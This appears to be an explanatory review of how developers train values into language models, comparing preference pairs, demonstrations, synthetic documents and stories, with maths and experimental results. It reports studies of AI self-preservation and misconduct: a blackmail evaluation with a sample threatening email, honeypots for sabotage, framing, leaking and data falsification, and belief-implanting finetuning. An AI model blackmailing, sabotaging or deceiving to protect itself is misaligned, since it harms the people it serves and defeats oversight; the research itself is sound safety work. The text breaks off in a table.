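# Whole stories and isolated demonstrations as ways of training values into language models

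## How preference pairs, demonstrations, documents and stories are used in training

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until its probabilities fit a huge body of writing. They then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions, writes code or handles email. Most developers also use this further training to give the model values, meaning stable tendencies to act in certain ways, such as telling the truth or accepting correction. The training examples are usually short and isolated. Each is a request with one good answer, or a request with two answers, the better of which is marked.

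Since 2025, several research groups have also trained models on articles, reports and fiction in which an AI character faces a choice, makes it for a reason and experiences the consequences. Researchers disagree about whether this material shapes a model's values differently from isolated answers. Both kinds of material are used in the same few training procedures, and some of the disagreement is about how those procedures work.

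### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published the data and code for every stage of developing a family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). This makes its recipe a convenient guide.

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the longest stage, it works through trillions of them and at every position predicts the next token from the ones before it. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other writing. A number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training procedure pushes it down through many small changes to the parameters. For a document of $T$ tokens the loss is

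$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss includes every token in the document, and the logarithm makes less probable tokens add more to it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

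The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Given the first half of a news report or the opening of a thriller about a rogue computer, it writes a plausible continuation. It has also learned expectations about how people and AIs behave, and these expectations are its pretraining prior.

Midtraining uses the same loss as pretraining but different documents. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers add mathematics, code, questions with answers and other specialized text, while keeping enough general text that the model does not lose what it already knows. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Two groups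 may therefore use different names for the same method. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which used machine-written documents to teach compassion, calls its method midtraining but describes it as mechanically equivalent to synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the more common name in safety research.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) turns the base model into something that answers. Each training example is a demonstration, made up of a prompt $x$ and one good response $y$. Formatting separates the user's part from the part of the Assistant, the character that the model plays when it talks to users. The usual loss is the document loss with the prompt left out of the sum:

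$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The prompt still influences every prediction, because it stands in front of the response, but the model gets no training in predicting the prompt itself. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 at its smaller size, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) counts about 2.3 million such examples, with responses from two other models, followed by about 200,000 preference pairs.

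A preference pair sets a better response $y_w$ beside a worse one $y_l$ for the same prompt. (The letters stand for "winner" and "loser".) The judge may be a person or another model. Many developers train on such pairs with the method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, known as DPO. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

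Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to a whole response, the product of its token probabilities, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly a shift away from the frozen copy counts.

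At the start the model and its copy agree, so both ratios are 1, the term in brackets is $\log \sigma(0)$, and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better response by 5 and lowers that of the worse one by 5, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$ and the loss falls to about 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change its parameters the most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it can fall even when the better response becomes less likely, as long as the worse one's log-probability drops further.

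In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), nobody supplies the response. The model writes its own, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common form of the objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

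where $D$ is now a set of prompts, $r(x, y)$ is the score and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has moved from its frozen copy. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a program that checks the answer. For values, it often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from preference pairs to predict which response a judge would choose. DPO is a shortcut through this procedure. The best possible solution of the RL objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one compares two responses. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss, so the developer needs no separate reward model.

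The training stages differ greatly in length. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, and about 9 days for everything afterwards. Midtraining took about a day and a half of the 47 days.

### One situation in four formats

Suppose an AI called Tern handles email for a shipping firm. It learns from one message that Marek, an engineer, will replace it with a newer system on Friday. It learns from another, which reached the inbox by mistake, that Marek is having an affair.

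For a preference pair, the prompt contains Tern's instructions and the two emails. The better response might be "Marek, I have attached handover notes and a list of open shipments." The worse one might be "Marek, call off Friday's replacement or your wife sees this email." The pair doesn't show whether the better response comes from respect for Marek's privacy, fear of discovery, or failure to notice that the affair could serve as leverage. The responses also differ in ways unrelated to blackmail, since the better one is politer and mentions shipments. The worse response reveals a motive, self-preservation, but the pair leaves unclear whether the fault lies in wanting to survive or only in the threat.

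A demonstration is a preference pair without the worse response. Here it consists of the same prompt followed by the note about handover and open shipments. The motive is as unclear as it was in the pair, and there is no longer a worse response to compare against. Because the note never mentions blackmail, an Assistant that rejected the opportunity would write the same text as one that overlooked it. A demonstration can also include reasons. If the response began with two sentences on why Tern will not use the affair, the loss would cover those sentences as well.

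An expository document drops the conversation altogether:

> Tern assistants manage correspondence for several shipping firms. An assistant that learns it will be replaced does not use private information to prevent it. People can only give an assistant access to their mail if they know it will never use that mail against them, and the firm decides which software to use.

This passage gives two reasons as a general rule that covers cases beyond Marek's. It doesn't show what following the rule is like from the inside, including whether a Tern assistant feels any pull towards the other course or what it does when the two reasons conflict. The passage also only describes such assistants, so a model could learn it as a fact without acting on it.

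A short story might run like this:

> Tern still had the hotel receipt open when a second email arrived, saying that a new system would take over on Friday. Tern saw that it could use the receipt to try to stop this, because Marek would give almost anything to keep it from his wife. But Marek had not shared his mail so that Tern could blackmail him with it, and the firm could replace Tern if it liked. Tern closed the receipt and wrote the handover notes. On Friday, Marek read the notes and found a shipment he would have missed.

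Unlike the demonstration, the story shows Tern's motive along with the action. Tern notices the opportunity and turns it down for a reason, whereas the demonstration left open the innocent explanation that Tern hadn't noticed it. The story also includes a consequence, which is slightly suspect because a reader could conclude that decency is wise when it is rewarded. It remains unclear whether Tern's choice is a rule for all AIs or one character's personal principle, and whether a chat model should take Tern as a description of itself.

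The training losses cover different parts of these texts. In the pair and the demonstration, the emails are in the prompt, and the model learns to predict only the responses. In the document and the story, it learns to predict everything, including the temptation and the happy ending. Sentence order also matters. Tern's reason appears before Tern closes the receipt, so the model predicts the action from a context that already contains the reason. But neither the document nor the story puts the Assistant in Tern's position. To change what a chat model does with a real inbox, they rely on the model applying something from its training text when the prompt doesn't mention it, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

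### How researchers make synthetic documents

Researchers have a language model write articles about an AI with the values they want, because thousands of such articles don't already exist. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) set out the method that many later groups adapted in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They aimed to change a model's factual beliefs, and many of the claims they used were deliberately false, such as that cakes need frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees.

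The researchers begin with what they call a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. They draw a list of key facts from it, and for each fact a language model brainstorms types of documents that might mention it online. The model turns each type into more specific ideas, writes several drafts for each idea, then criticizes and revises every draft. The researchers then train the target model on the results as if they were more pretraining text, usually with one pass through about 40,000 documents.

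Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the new beliefs. In June 2025 they added a correction. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts was not given the brief, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had mostly been fixing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. This suggests that consistency between documents matters a good deal. Another of their tests supports this, since plain paraphrases of the brief did about as well as the varied documents on their most demanding measure of belief.

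The method made models believe all but the most implausible claims, although the beliefs could be inconsistent. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve a physics problem but picked the true law when shown both and asked which was more likely. Later work by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that SDF often, but not always, produces genuine beliefs.

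Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adapted the method to values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave and why, rather than from a false fact. A preamble describes the goal of producing a large, varied set of documents from a world in which this constitution governs all Claude models. Claude lists about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes, one of which might be a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. It drafts documents for each subtype using the constitution as a reference, and a fresh instance of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft. Claude is told to write critical and neutral documents as well as friendly ones, but any words they attribute to Claude must fit the constitution.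 It is also told not to use common names such as Chen and Sarah, because language models otherwise reuse the same few names.

Kutasov and colleagues generated one set of stories with a simpler method. They gave a base model the constitution, a title and a sentence introducing a story by Claude about a superintelligent AI that embodies the constitution, then let the model continue. The stories were plainly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

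### The blackmail test

The Tern example is modeled on the best-known test in this research, the agentic misalignment evaluation, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2025. It casts a model as an office agent that could harm people to protect itself or its goal. In a public version, Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) sets the scene and gives the model a goal, such as serving American interests. A user message then delivers a batch of company emails. By default, the emails contain the compromising information and show that the firm now has a different goal and will replace the AI.

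Researchers can state the goal openly, leave it implicit in the emails or remove it. They can also replace the threat of replacement with a milder restriction, or remove the threat. Two other scenarios test whether the model will leak confidential information or let a person die in a fire by preventing a rescue. A second language model reads each response and scores it 1 if the harmful action occurred and 0 if not. The average over many runs is the misalignment rate, called the blackmail rate in the blackmail scenario. In ten runs of the public version, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.9 and GPT-4o scored 0, compared with 0.96 and 0.15 in the original study.

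All runs share one basic scenario, so a low blackmail rate shows good behaviour there and perhaps nowhere else. With only ten runs, each one moves the score by ten percentage points. Louis Thomson reported in 2026 that the scoring counts blackmail only when the model mentions the leverage in an email to the victim, so it misses attempts that take another route. A model that has read about the test may also recognize it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models that finished pretraining before the test became public. They also averaged the results of the blackmail scenario with those of two other honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), in which the AI can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

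### Format, content and quantity

When researchers find that a model trained on stories blackmails less than one trained on demonstrations, they have usually changed three things at once.

One difference is the format. Training uses either continuous text with a loss on every token or a conversation with a loss on the response alone. This distinction is less sharp than it looks. OpenAI's finetuning service accepted only conversations, so when Wang and colleagues wanted to train the company's models on documents, they put a fixed tag in the user's message and the entire document in the Assistant's reply. The models took up the false beliefs more strongly and lost more of their general ability.

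The content usually changes too, especially the stated reasons. The story about Tern gives a motive that the bare demonstration lacks, so a difference in results could come from the motive rather than the narrative form. A fair comparison would include the same reasons in the demonstration, in the Assistant's own words.

The datasets in *Teaching Claude Why* range from 3 million tokens of conversations in which users ask for advice, through 14 million tokens of stories in one early experiment, to more than 300 million tokens of mixed documents. Comparing token totals across formats can be misleading. A set of about 10,000 conversations built on temptation scenarios came to 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 per conversation, but that count includes the prompts, which a response-only loss leaves out.

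Some experiments change one feature of the training data and hold others mostly fixed. Kutasov and colleagues turned documents into conversations by having Claude invent a question that each document, lightly reworded, would answer. This changed the format but kept most of the content. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well with one trained on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. Both sets came from Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), contained roughly 340 million tokens each, and took the same forms, from news articles to film plots. The comparison isolates the effect of what the AI characters do, but not the effect of giving reasons, because the documents in both sets explain why the AI chose as it did.

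## The case for stories: they show motives and consequences along with actions

People who want to train models on whole stories make two claims. The first, which is older than chat models, is that a story shows what the character wanted, what else it could have done, and how things turned out, which a single good answer usually doesn't. The second, which took shape in 2024 and 2025, is that language models have already absorbed many stories about machines that turn on people, and that better stories are a natural way to counter them. Anthropic has since published some of the best-known experiments supporting the second claim.

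### Turning stories into rewards

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that software agents could learn human values from stories. Agents need to learn values, they argued, because programmers cannot list everything an agent should avoid doing. Riedl explained the choice of stories in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). Writers can hardly avoid putting their values into their work. Their heroes tend to behave as their society thinks people should, and their villains tend to suffer for behaving otherwise. Almost anyone can tell a story, so people who can't program could also teach a machine.

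Harrison and Riedl's best-known example, from *Towards Learning From Stories* (2016), is a trip to the pharmacy. It takes place in a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring drugs home, preferably the strong ones, which require both money and a prescription. It can deal with the bank teller and the pharmacist, or it can steal. An agent rewarded only for coming home with the strong drugs will tend to steal them, because theft takes the fewest steps.

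The method turns stories into rewards that favor honest shopping. It merges many accounts of the same errand into a plot graph, a chart of which events must come before others and which never occur in the same story. A program then lays out every story the graph allows as a branching tree (213 stories in the pharmacy case) and tracks the agent's place in it. Each time the agent reaches the next event on a branch, it earns 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event, so an event in half the stories earns 5. The agent loses a point for any other action, including theft, which occurs in none of the stories.

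After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. The medical examination failed a quarter of the time. When that happened, the agent tried the doctor's office, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

Harrison and Riedl had drawn this plot graph by hand, so the experiment shows that the rewards work once someone has extracted the right events from the stories. Later that year, in *Learning From Stories* (2016), they used stories by crowd workers to teach their system, Quixote, to stage a bank robbery. They first tried ordinary rewards without any stories. When they rewarded the robber for leaving with the money, he walked in, emptied the register and left without dealing with anyone. When they rewarded him for reaching any ending, the police arrested him before he had taken anything. Neither version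 matched the crowd workers' stories, and Quixote instead rewarded the steps those stories had in common.

Quixote rewards whatever storytellers treat as the normal course of events, so the procedure that produced an honest customer could also train an agent to rob a bank in the usual way. It discards most of a story, because the plot graph records only events and their order. A customer who pays because stealing is wrong follows the same path through the graph as one who pays because he fears arrest. In Georgia Tech's 2016 announcement of the work, Riedl called the system a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

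The longer-term plan was to feed a computer the stories of an entire culture and have it infer the values behind them. Flatow objected that a machine trained on television would learn that everything was about shooting. Riedl replied that machine learning picks up the most frequent patterns, and that stories about antiheroes are a small minority of those a society has produced.

### What motives and consequences add to a judgement

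*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used *Goofus and Gallant*, an educational comic strip that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one. It presents the learned norms as a prior, a starting set of expectations about good conduct that could complement learning from imitation or preferences.

A year later, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, made it possible to measure what each part of a story contributes. They noted that earlier datasets either took actions out of their setting or left out people's motives and the results of their actions. Crowd workers wrote 12,000 seven-sentence stories, each with a norm, a situation and an intention, followed by a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence.

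In one story, people are expected to keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. If he walks her on the leash for an hour, she flops on the floor when they get home. If he lets her run free, she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control. Both actions serve the same intention, so a reader can't distinguish them by whether James gets what he wants.

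Emelin and colleagues trained a language model to label actions as moral or immoral and varied how much of the story it received. On three deliberately difficult test sets, its accuracy was 79 to 84% with the action alone, 87 to 92% with the norm added, and 90 to 93% with the situation and intention added as well. With the consequence included, accuracy reached 99%.

The last jump is weaker evidence for showing consequences than it looks, because the crowd workers had mostly given good actions pleasant results and bad actions unpleasant ones. The model could therefore judge an action by whether the story ended pleasantly. When the consequence was the only thing added to the action, accuracy was still 98 or 99%. A chat model could pick up a similar shortcut from stories that, like Tern's, reward the decent choice.

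Situation and intention together added only one to four percentage points, while the rule alone had added seven to nine. This counts slightly against the view that stories teach more than principles do. However, the task was to judge conduct, and a model can do that well without behaving well.

A second experiment came closer to behaviour by asking models to write the action themselves. Human judges found that 69% of the intended moral actions respected the norm, and 78% did when the model had also seen the consequence. When the model was told to write an immoral action, seeing the consequence lowered the share that broke the norm from 62% to 59%. The judges rated only 200 samples, so differences of this size could be noise. An agent deciding what to do would also have to predict the consequence instead of being shown it, and a large collection of stories might help it do that.

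### Fiction about AIs that behave well

Pretraining large language models has nearly achieved what Riedl planned, by accident, because the training text includes a good part of what several cultures have written. In *Aligning LLM-Powered Agents*, Roger Dearnaley (2024) therefore asked people to start writing fiction.

In *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction* (2024), Dearnaley observes that a language model can imitate any character it has read enough about, real or fictional. An aligned AI would have to be almost entirely selfless, and real people seldom are. No aligned superintelligence exists to describe, so writers have to invent one. Existing fiction offers few good examples, though Jarvis, the dependable computer assistant in the *Iron Man* films, is a better one than the machines of *I, Robot*. If models had read enough about such characters, a short prompt might evoke the whole pattern of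 motives and behaviour.

Dearnaley listed nine criteria for these stories. The AI should be wiser and more capable than the people around it and love all of them much as a parent or grandparent would. It should value its own survival only as a means of helping them. It never malfunctions or rebels, and neither flattery nor insults change how it treats anyone. Its first description should include the phrase "aligned to", so that the words become a reliable cue in later prompts. If it has a powerful enemy, the enemy must be another kind of being, because an evil AI would set a bad example even as the villain.

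Dearnaley named several difficulties with the proposal. Characters this reliable tend to cut a plot short. A model that imitates a fictional character may also imitate the author, whose motives can differ from the character's. Dearnaley also estimated that commissioning enough novels to make up a noticeable share of GPT-4's pretraining text would cost about $10 billion, roughly a hundred times the reported cost of training the model. Machine-written fiction has since made cost a much less serious objection.

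Alexander Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025) proposes that text about misaligned AIs makes the models trained on it less aligned. If the AIs in a model's pretraining text mostly deceive people and resist shutdown, the model may learn to predict the same behavior from the Assistant. Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested filtering out such text or giving more weight to text about AIs that behave well.

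Turner's worry, like Riedl's answer about antiheroes, depends on how common each kind of character is. Decent characters may well outnumber villains across all of a culture's stories, but villains could still dominate the much smaller set of stories about AIs. If they do, and a model draws on that set to predict how an AI would act, the decent characters in other stories would do little to help.

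Turner's hypothesis also fits poorly with the claim that models learn from consequences. Rogue computers in fiction often lose. If models took the lesson that Riedl expected from a villain's downfall, those defeats would serve as warnings. Under Turner's hypothesis, models pick up the behaviour anyway. Dearnaley's ban on evil AIs rests on the same assumption, as does Anthropic's rule that Claude must never misbehave in the company's synthetic documents, because the model in training could copy the misbehaviour. The people now writing stories for models therefore rely much more on good examples than on punished bad ones.

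Some people doubt that pretraining text matters this much. Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects later training to influence a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. Tice and colleagues have since tested the hypothesis in controlled experiments.

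### Why a test can resemble the opening of a thriller

Anthropic's version of the case began as an attempt to explain why its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail and similar behaviour. Training for other abilities might have had bad side effects. The safety training might also have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

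They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all safety training at the time was ordinary chat, whereas the blackmail test puts the model in charge of an email account. They also observed that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model with no special treatment. If the rewards were causing the problem, we would expect it to get worse. This is a reasonable argument against the first explanation, but a weaker one against the second, because those training runs used only harmlessness exercises and couldn't reveal side effects of training in other areas, such as coding.

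On this account, the model responds to the test scenario as if it were the beginning of a dramatic story. It predicts what a threatened office computer would do next based on the thrillers in its training data.

A formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose that the model's behaviour is a weighted average over the characters it might be playing:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_c p(c \mid s)\, p(a \mid c, s)$$

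Here $s$ is the situation in the prompt, $a$ is an action such as blackmail, and $c$ is a possible character. The weight $p(c \mid s)$ is how strongly the situation suggests that character, and $p(a \mid c, s)$ is the chance that the character takes the action. For example, there might be only two characters, a ruthless AI that blackmails 90% of the time and a decent one that does so 10% of the time. With equal weights, the blackmail rate is 50%. If the weight on the ruthless AI drops to 20%, the rate falls to 26%.

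A neural network need not contain any such list of characters, but the formula separates two effects that stories could have. They could make a decent AI the more likely character in a tense situation, or they could change what a given character does there. The formula also shows how safety training could succeed in chat and fail elsewhere. Chat training makes the Claude character very likely in a conversation that looks like chat, but may barely raise its likelihood when the prompt looks like a thriller.

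Kutasov and colleagues tested part of this with a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. They sometimes called the AI Claude and sometimes gave it another name chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names. If the same holds for the shipping firm's email assistant, the firm would be safer calling it Claude than Tern, even though the underlying network would be the same.

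The result fits the idea that safety training changed one character and left the others much as pretraining had made them. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the misbehaviour, because swapping the name doesn't show where the behaviour under the other names came from. Another possible explanation is that the name Claude made the model suspect that Anthropic was testing it. The model also misbehaved fairly often even under the name Claude, so slipping out of character can't be the whole problem.

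### What happened when Anthropic added stories

Kutasov and colleagues point out, much as Riedl and Harrison did, that nobody can list every kind of situation, so safety training can't be written for each one. Stories offered a way to change what the model expects of AIs in general.

They also preferred narrative because a narrator can describe what a character feels, which options it considers and why it rejects some of them, without having to fit any of this into a reply to a user. With narrative, developers also don't have to write reasoning directly into the model's scratchpad, where it works through a problem before answering.

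In a small first experiment, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then on a generic set of chat transcripts. A comparison model got only the chat training. Although none of the stories targeted blackmail, the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots.

This is good evidence that the stories had an effect, because they were the only difference between the two models. But the comparison model was trained on nothing in their place, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stories from that of any other text about well-behaved AIs. A set of news reports about the same AIs making the same choices would be a useful control. The prompt for the stories also included the constitution, so the model trained on them may have picked up some of the constitution's principles that way.

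The second experiment used about 12,000 stories averaging about 2,500 tokens each, or roughly 30 million tokens in total. Kutasov and colleagues wrote them to show good psychological health. The characters set boundaries, deal with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration often includes an inner monologue or describes how a character handles an emotion. Many of the stories are just about a trying conversation with a user.

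Kutasov and colleagues' reasoning differs sharply from Dearnaley's. Dearnaley wanted AI characters without human psychology, on the grounds that evolution had no part in making them, and wanted them to be so completely selfless that nobody in the story would remark on it. Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology. They hoped that if the Assistant had the habits of a mentally healthy person, its good behaviour would extend to new situations as such a person's would. Their character sets boundaries and manages self-criticism, which implies a self to look after that Dearnaley's ideal AI scarcely has. No published comparison shows which kind of character works better.

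Adding the psychological-health stories to Anthropic's existing documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The comparison is stronger than in the first experiment because both models had already trained on documents about good AI behaviour. The story model trained on more text, but that probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a mixture of over 300 million tokens reduced blackmail from over 60% to 25%, a factor of about 2.4. If each 30 million tokens had contributed the same proportional cut, each would have reduced blackmail by a factor of only about 1.1. This rough estimate would be too low if the existing documents in the story experiment formed a much smaller set.

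Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. They think the focus on psychological health is important, but allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. To find out, researchers would need to keep the plots fixed and remove the inner monologue, or compare healthy characters with merely obedient ones. Changing only the endings would test the old claim about consequences. These experiments provide almost no evidence for or against that claim.

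The most striking result in Anthropic's post is a fall in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The training behind it combined a large mixture of documents about the constitution with an emphasis on positive stories, so the fall can't be attributed to stories alone. The 300-million-token mixture, which reached 25%, also contained some stories, and neither figure isolates their effect. The documents clearly contributed a good deal. When Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of writing about the constitution, documents that imitated ordinary pretraining text were the most effective, both on blackmail and on questions about the constitution. In a separate experiment, 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives ethical advice brought misbehaviour close to zero, so stories were not the method that needed the fewest tokens.

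## The case for demonstrations that explain themselves

Anthropic's advice conversations support a rival to the case for fiction, the view that demonstrations are enough to teach a model values if the responses are good and include the reasons behind them. On this view, Tern's note about handover and open shipments teaches little because it doesn't explain why Tern ignored the affair, and a better response in the same format would fix that.

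Demonstrations also have the advantage of training the Assistant directly, without relying on out-of-context reasoning. However, few researchers favor using demonstrations alone. Kutasov and colleagues, who supply much of the evidence for demonstrations, combine them with documents.

### Putting the rules into the reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) described an early version of the idea for models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers had used written safety rules to decide which responses were good, but the model had to infer those rules from labelled examples alone. OpenAI blamed this for inefficient learning and poor judgement in borderline cases.

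The company first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model safety-related requests along with the text of the relevant rules, and collected the chains of thought and answers. A reward model that also had access to the rules filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI then deleted the rules from the prompts and finetuned on what was left. Ignoring the filter, the loss is

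$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(z, y) \sim p(\cdot \mid s, x)}\left[\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the request, $s$ the rules, $z$ the chain of thought and $y$ the answer. The rules influence how the model writes the training text, but they are missing from the prompt during training. To predict a chain of thought that cites a rule, the model therefore has to learn the rule. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same reward model providing the score.

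In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking how to take untraceable payments for a pornography site so the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, recalls that its policy forbids helping people evade the law, detects the attempt to trick it, and refuses. A bare demonstration would contain only the refusal, and a model could learn from it to refuse all coded messages, or anything to do with pornography.

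OpenAI's o1, which had this training, resisted more attempts to get around its rules than GPT-4o and rival models did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways. The reasons were also limited, since "the policy forbids this" explains a refusal without explaining the policy.

### Declining a temptation, with and without reasons

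Anthropic's later experiments come closer to testing whether reasons help. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy for blackmail, training on similar temptations. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competitor. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the AI declined. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

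They then generated the responses with extra instructions in the system message, which they removed before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the AI declined. This time misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. The pattern was similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

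Two transcripts show the difference between the plain and improved sets. In the plain one, an AI that assesses damaged ships is competing with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The AI writes at length about its own goals and the rival's poor safety record, then rules out sabotage in a single sentence about integrity. In the improved one, an AI tempted to alter performance data reasons that doing so would be falsification and that, although the test is unfair, the right response is to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The plain responses also gave some reasons, but in much less space.

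Training on 10,000 correct decisions still had surprisingly little effect, perhaps partly because the plain responses came from the model itself. If the model already declined in 78% of the training scenarios, and the researchers kept exactly those responses, training could lower the average loss by at most $-\log 0.78$, or about 0.25 per response. That is tiny compared with the total loss on a response of several hundred tokens. Responses written under extra instructions differ throughout from what the model would normally write, so they give it much more to learn.

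The instructions also asked for transparency and deference to humans, besides changing the amount of reasoning, so the responses may have shown an AI with somewhat different values. A stricter test would keep the improved responses and delete only the sentences that give reasons. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that correct actions alone are a weak way to teach values.

A model can learn harmful behavior even from demonstrations selected for correct actions. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an agent using software tools, with no written reasoning. In some records the agent did something harmful while completing its task, such as slowing down another service's program. After this training, the model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of an agentic misalignment scenario, up from 4.6%. When Dixit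 removed every harmful action from the records, the rate was still 24.6%. Training on records that were harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%.

Something in the remaining, innocent-looking steps evidently caused the effect, though Dixit could not tell whether it was the choice of tools or their order. The finding comes from one model and one test prompt, and the records contained no reasons that might have counteracted the effect. But the result suggests that developers can't judge a demonstration only by checking what the agent did.

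### Advice to people who face a dilemma

A serious drawback of training on temptations is that the training resembles the test, so a model might learn to behave well in stories about office sabotage and nowhere else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data much less like the test, and settled on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

In one example, a man who runs cybersecurity for a power grid asks about a rule requiring staff to approve any automated defence that affects more than 10% of the network. The rule followed an accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay while staff decide. He wonders whether to raise the limit to 20 or 25%. Claude declines to name a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid and should be made by the people responsible for it. It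 suggests finding out what caused the accident and looks for ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

Three million tokens of such conversations did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of temptations.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour on three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Declined temptations, 30M tokens | 15% |
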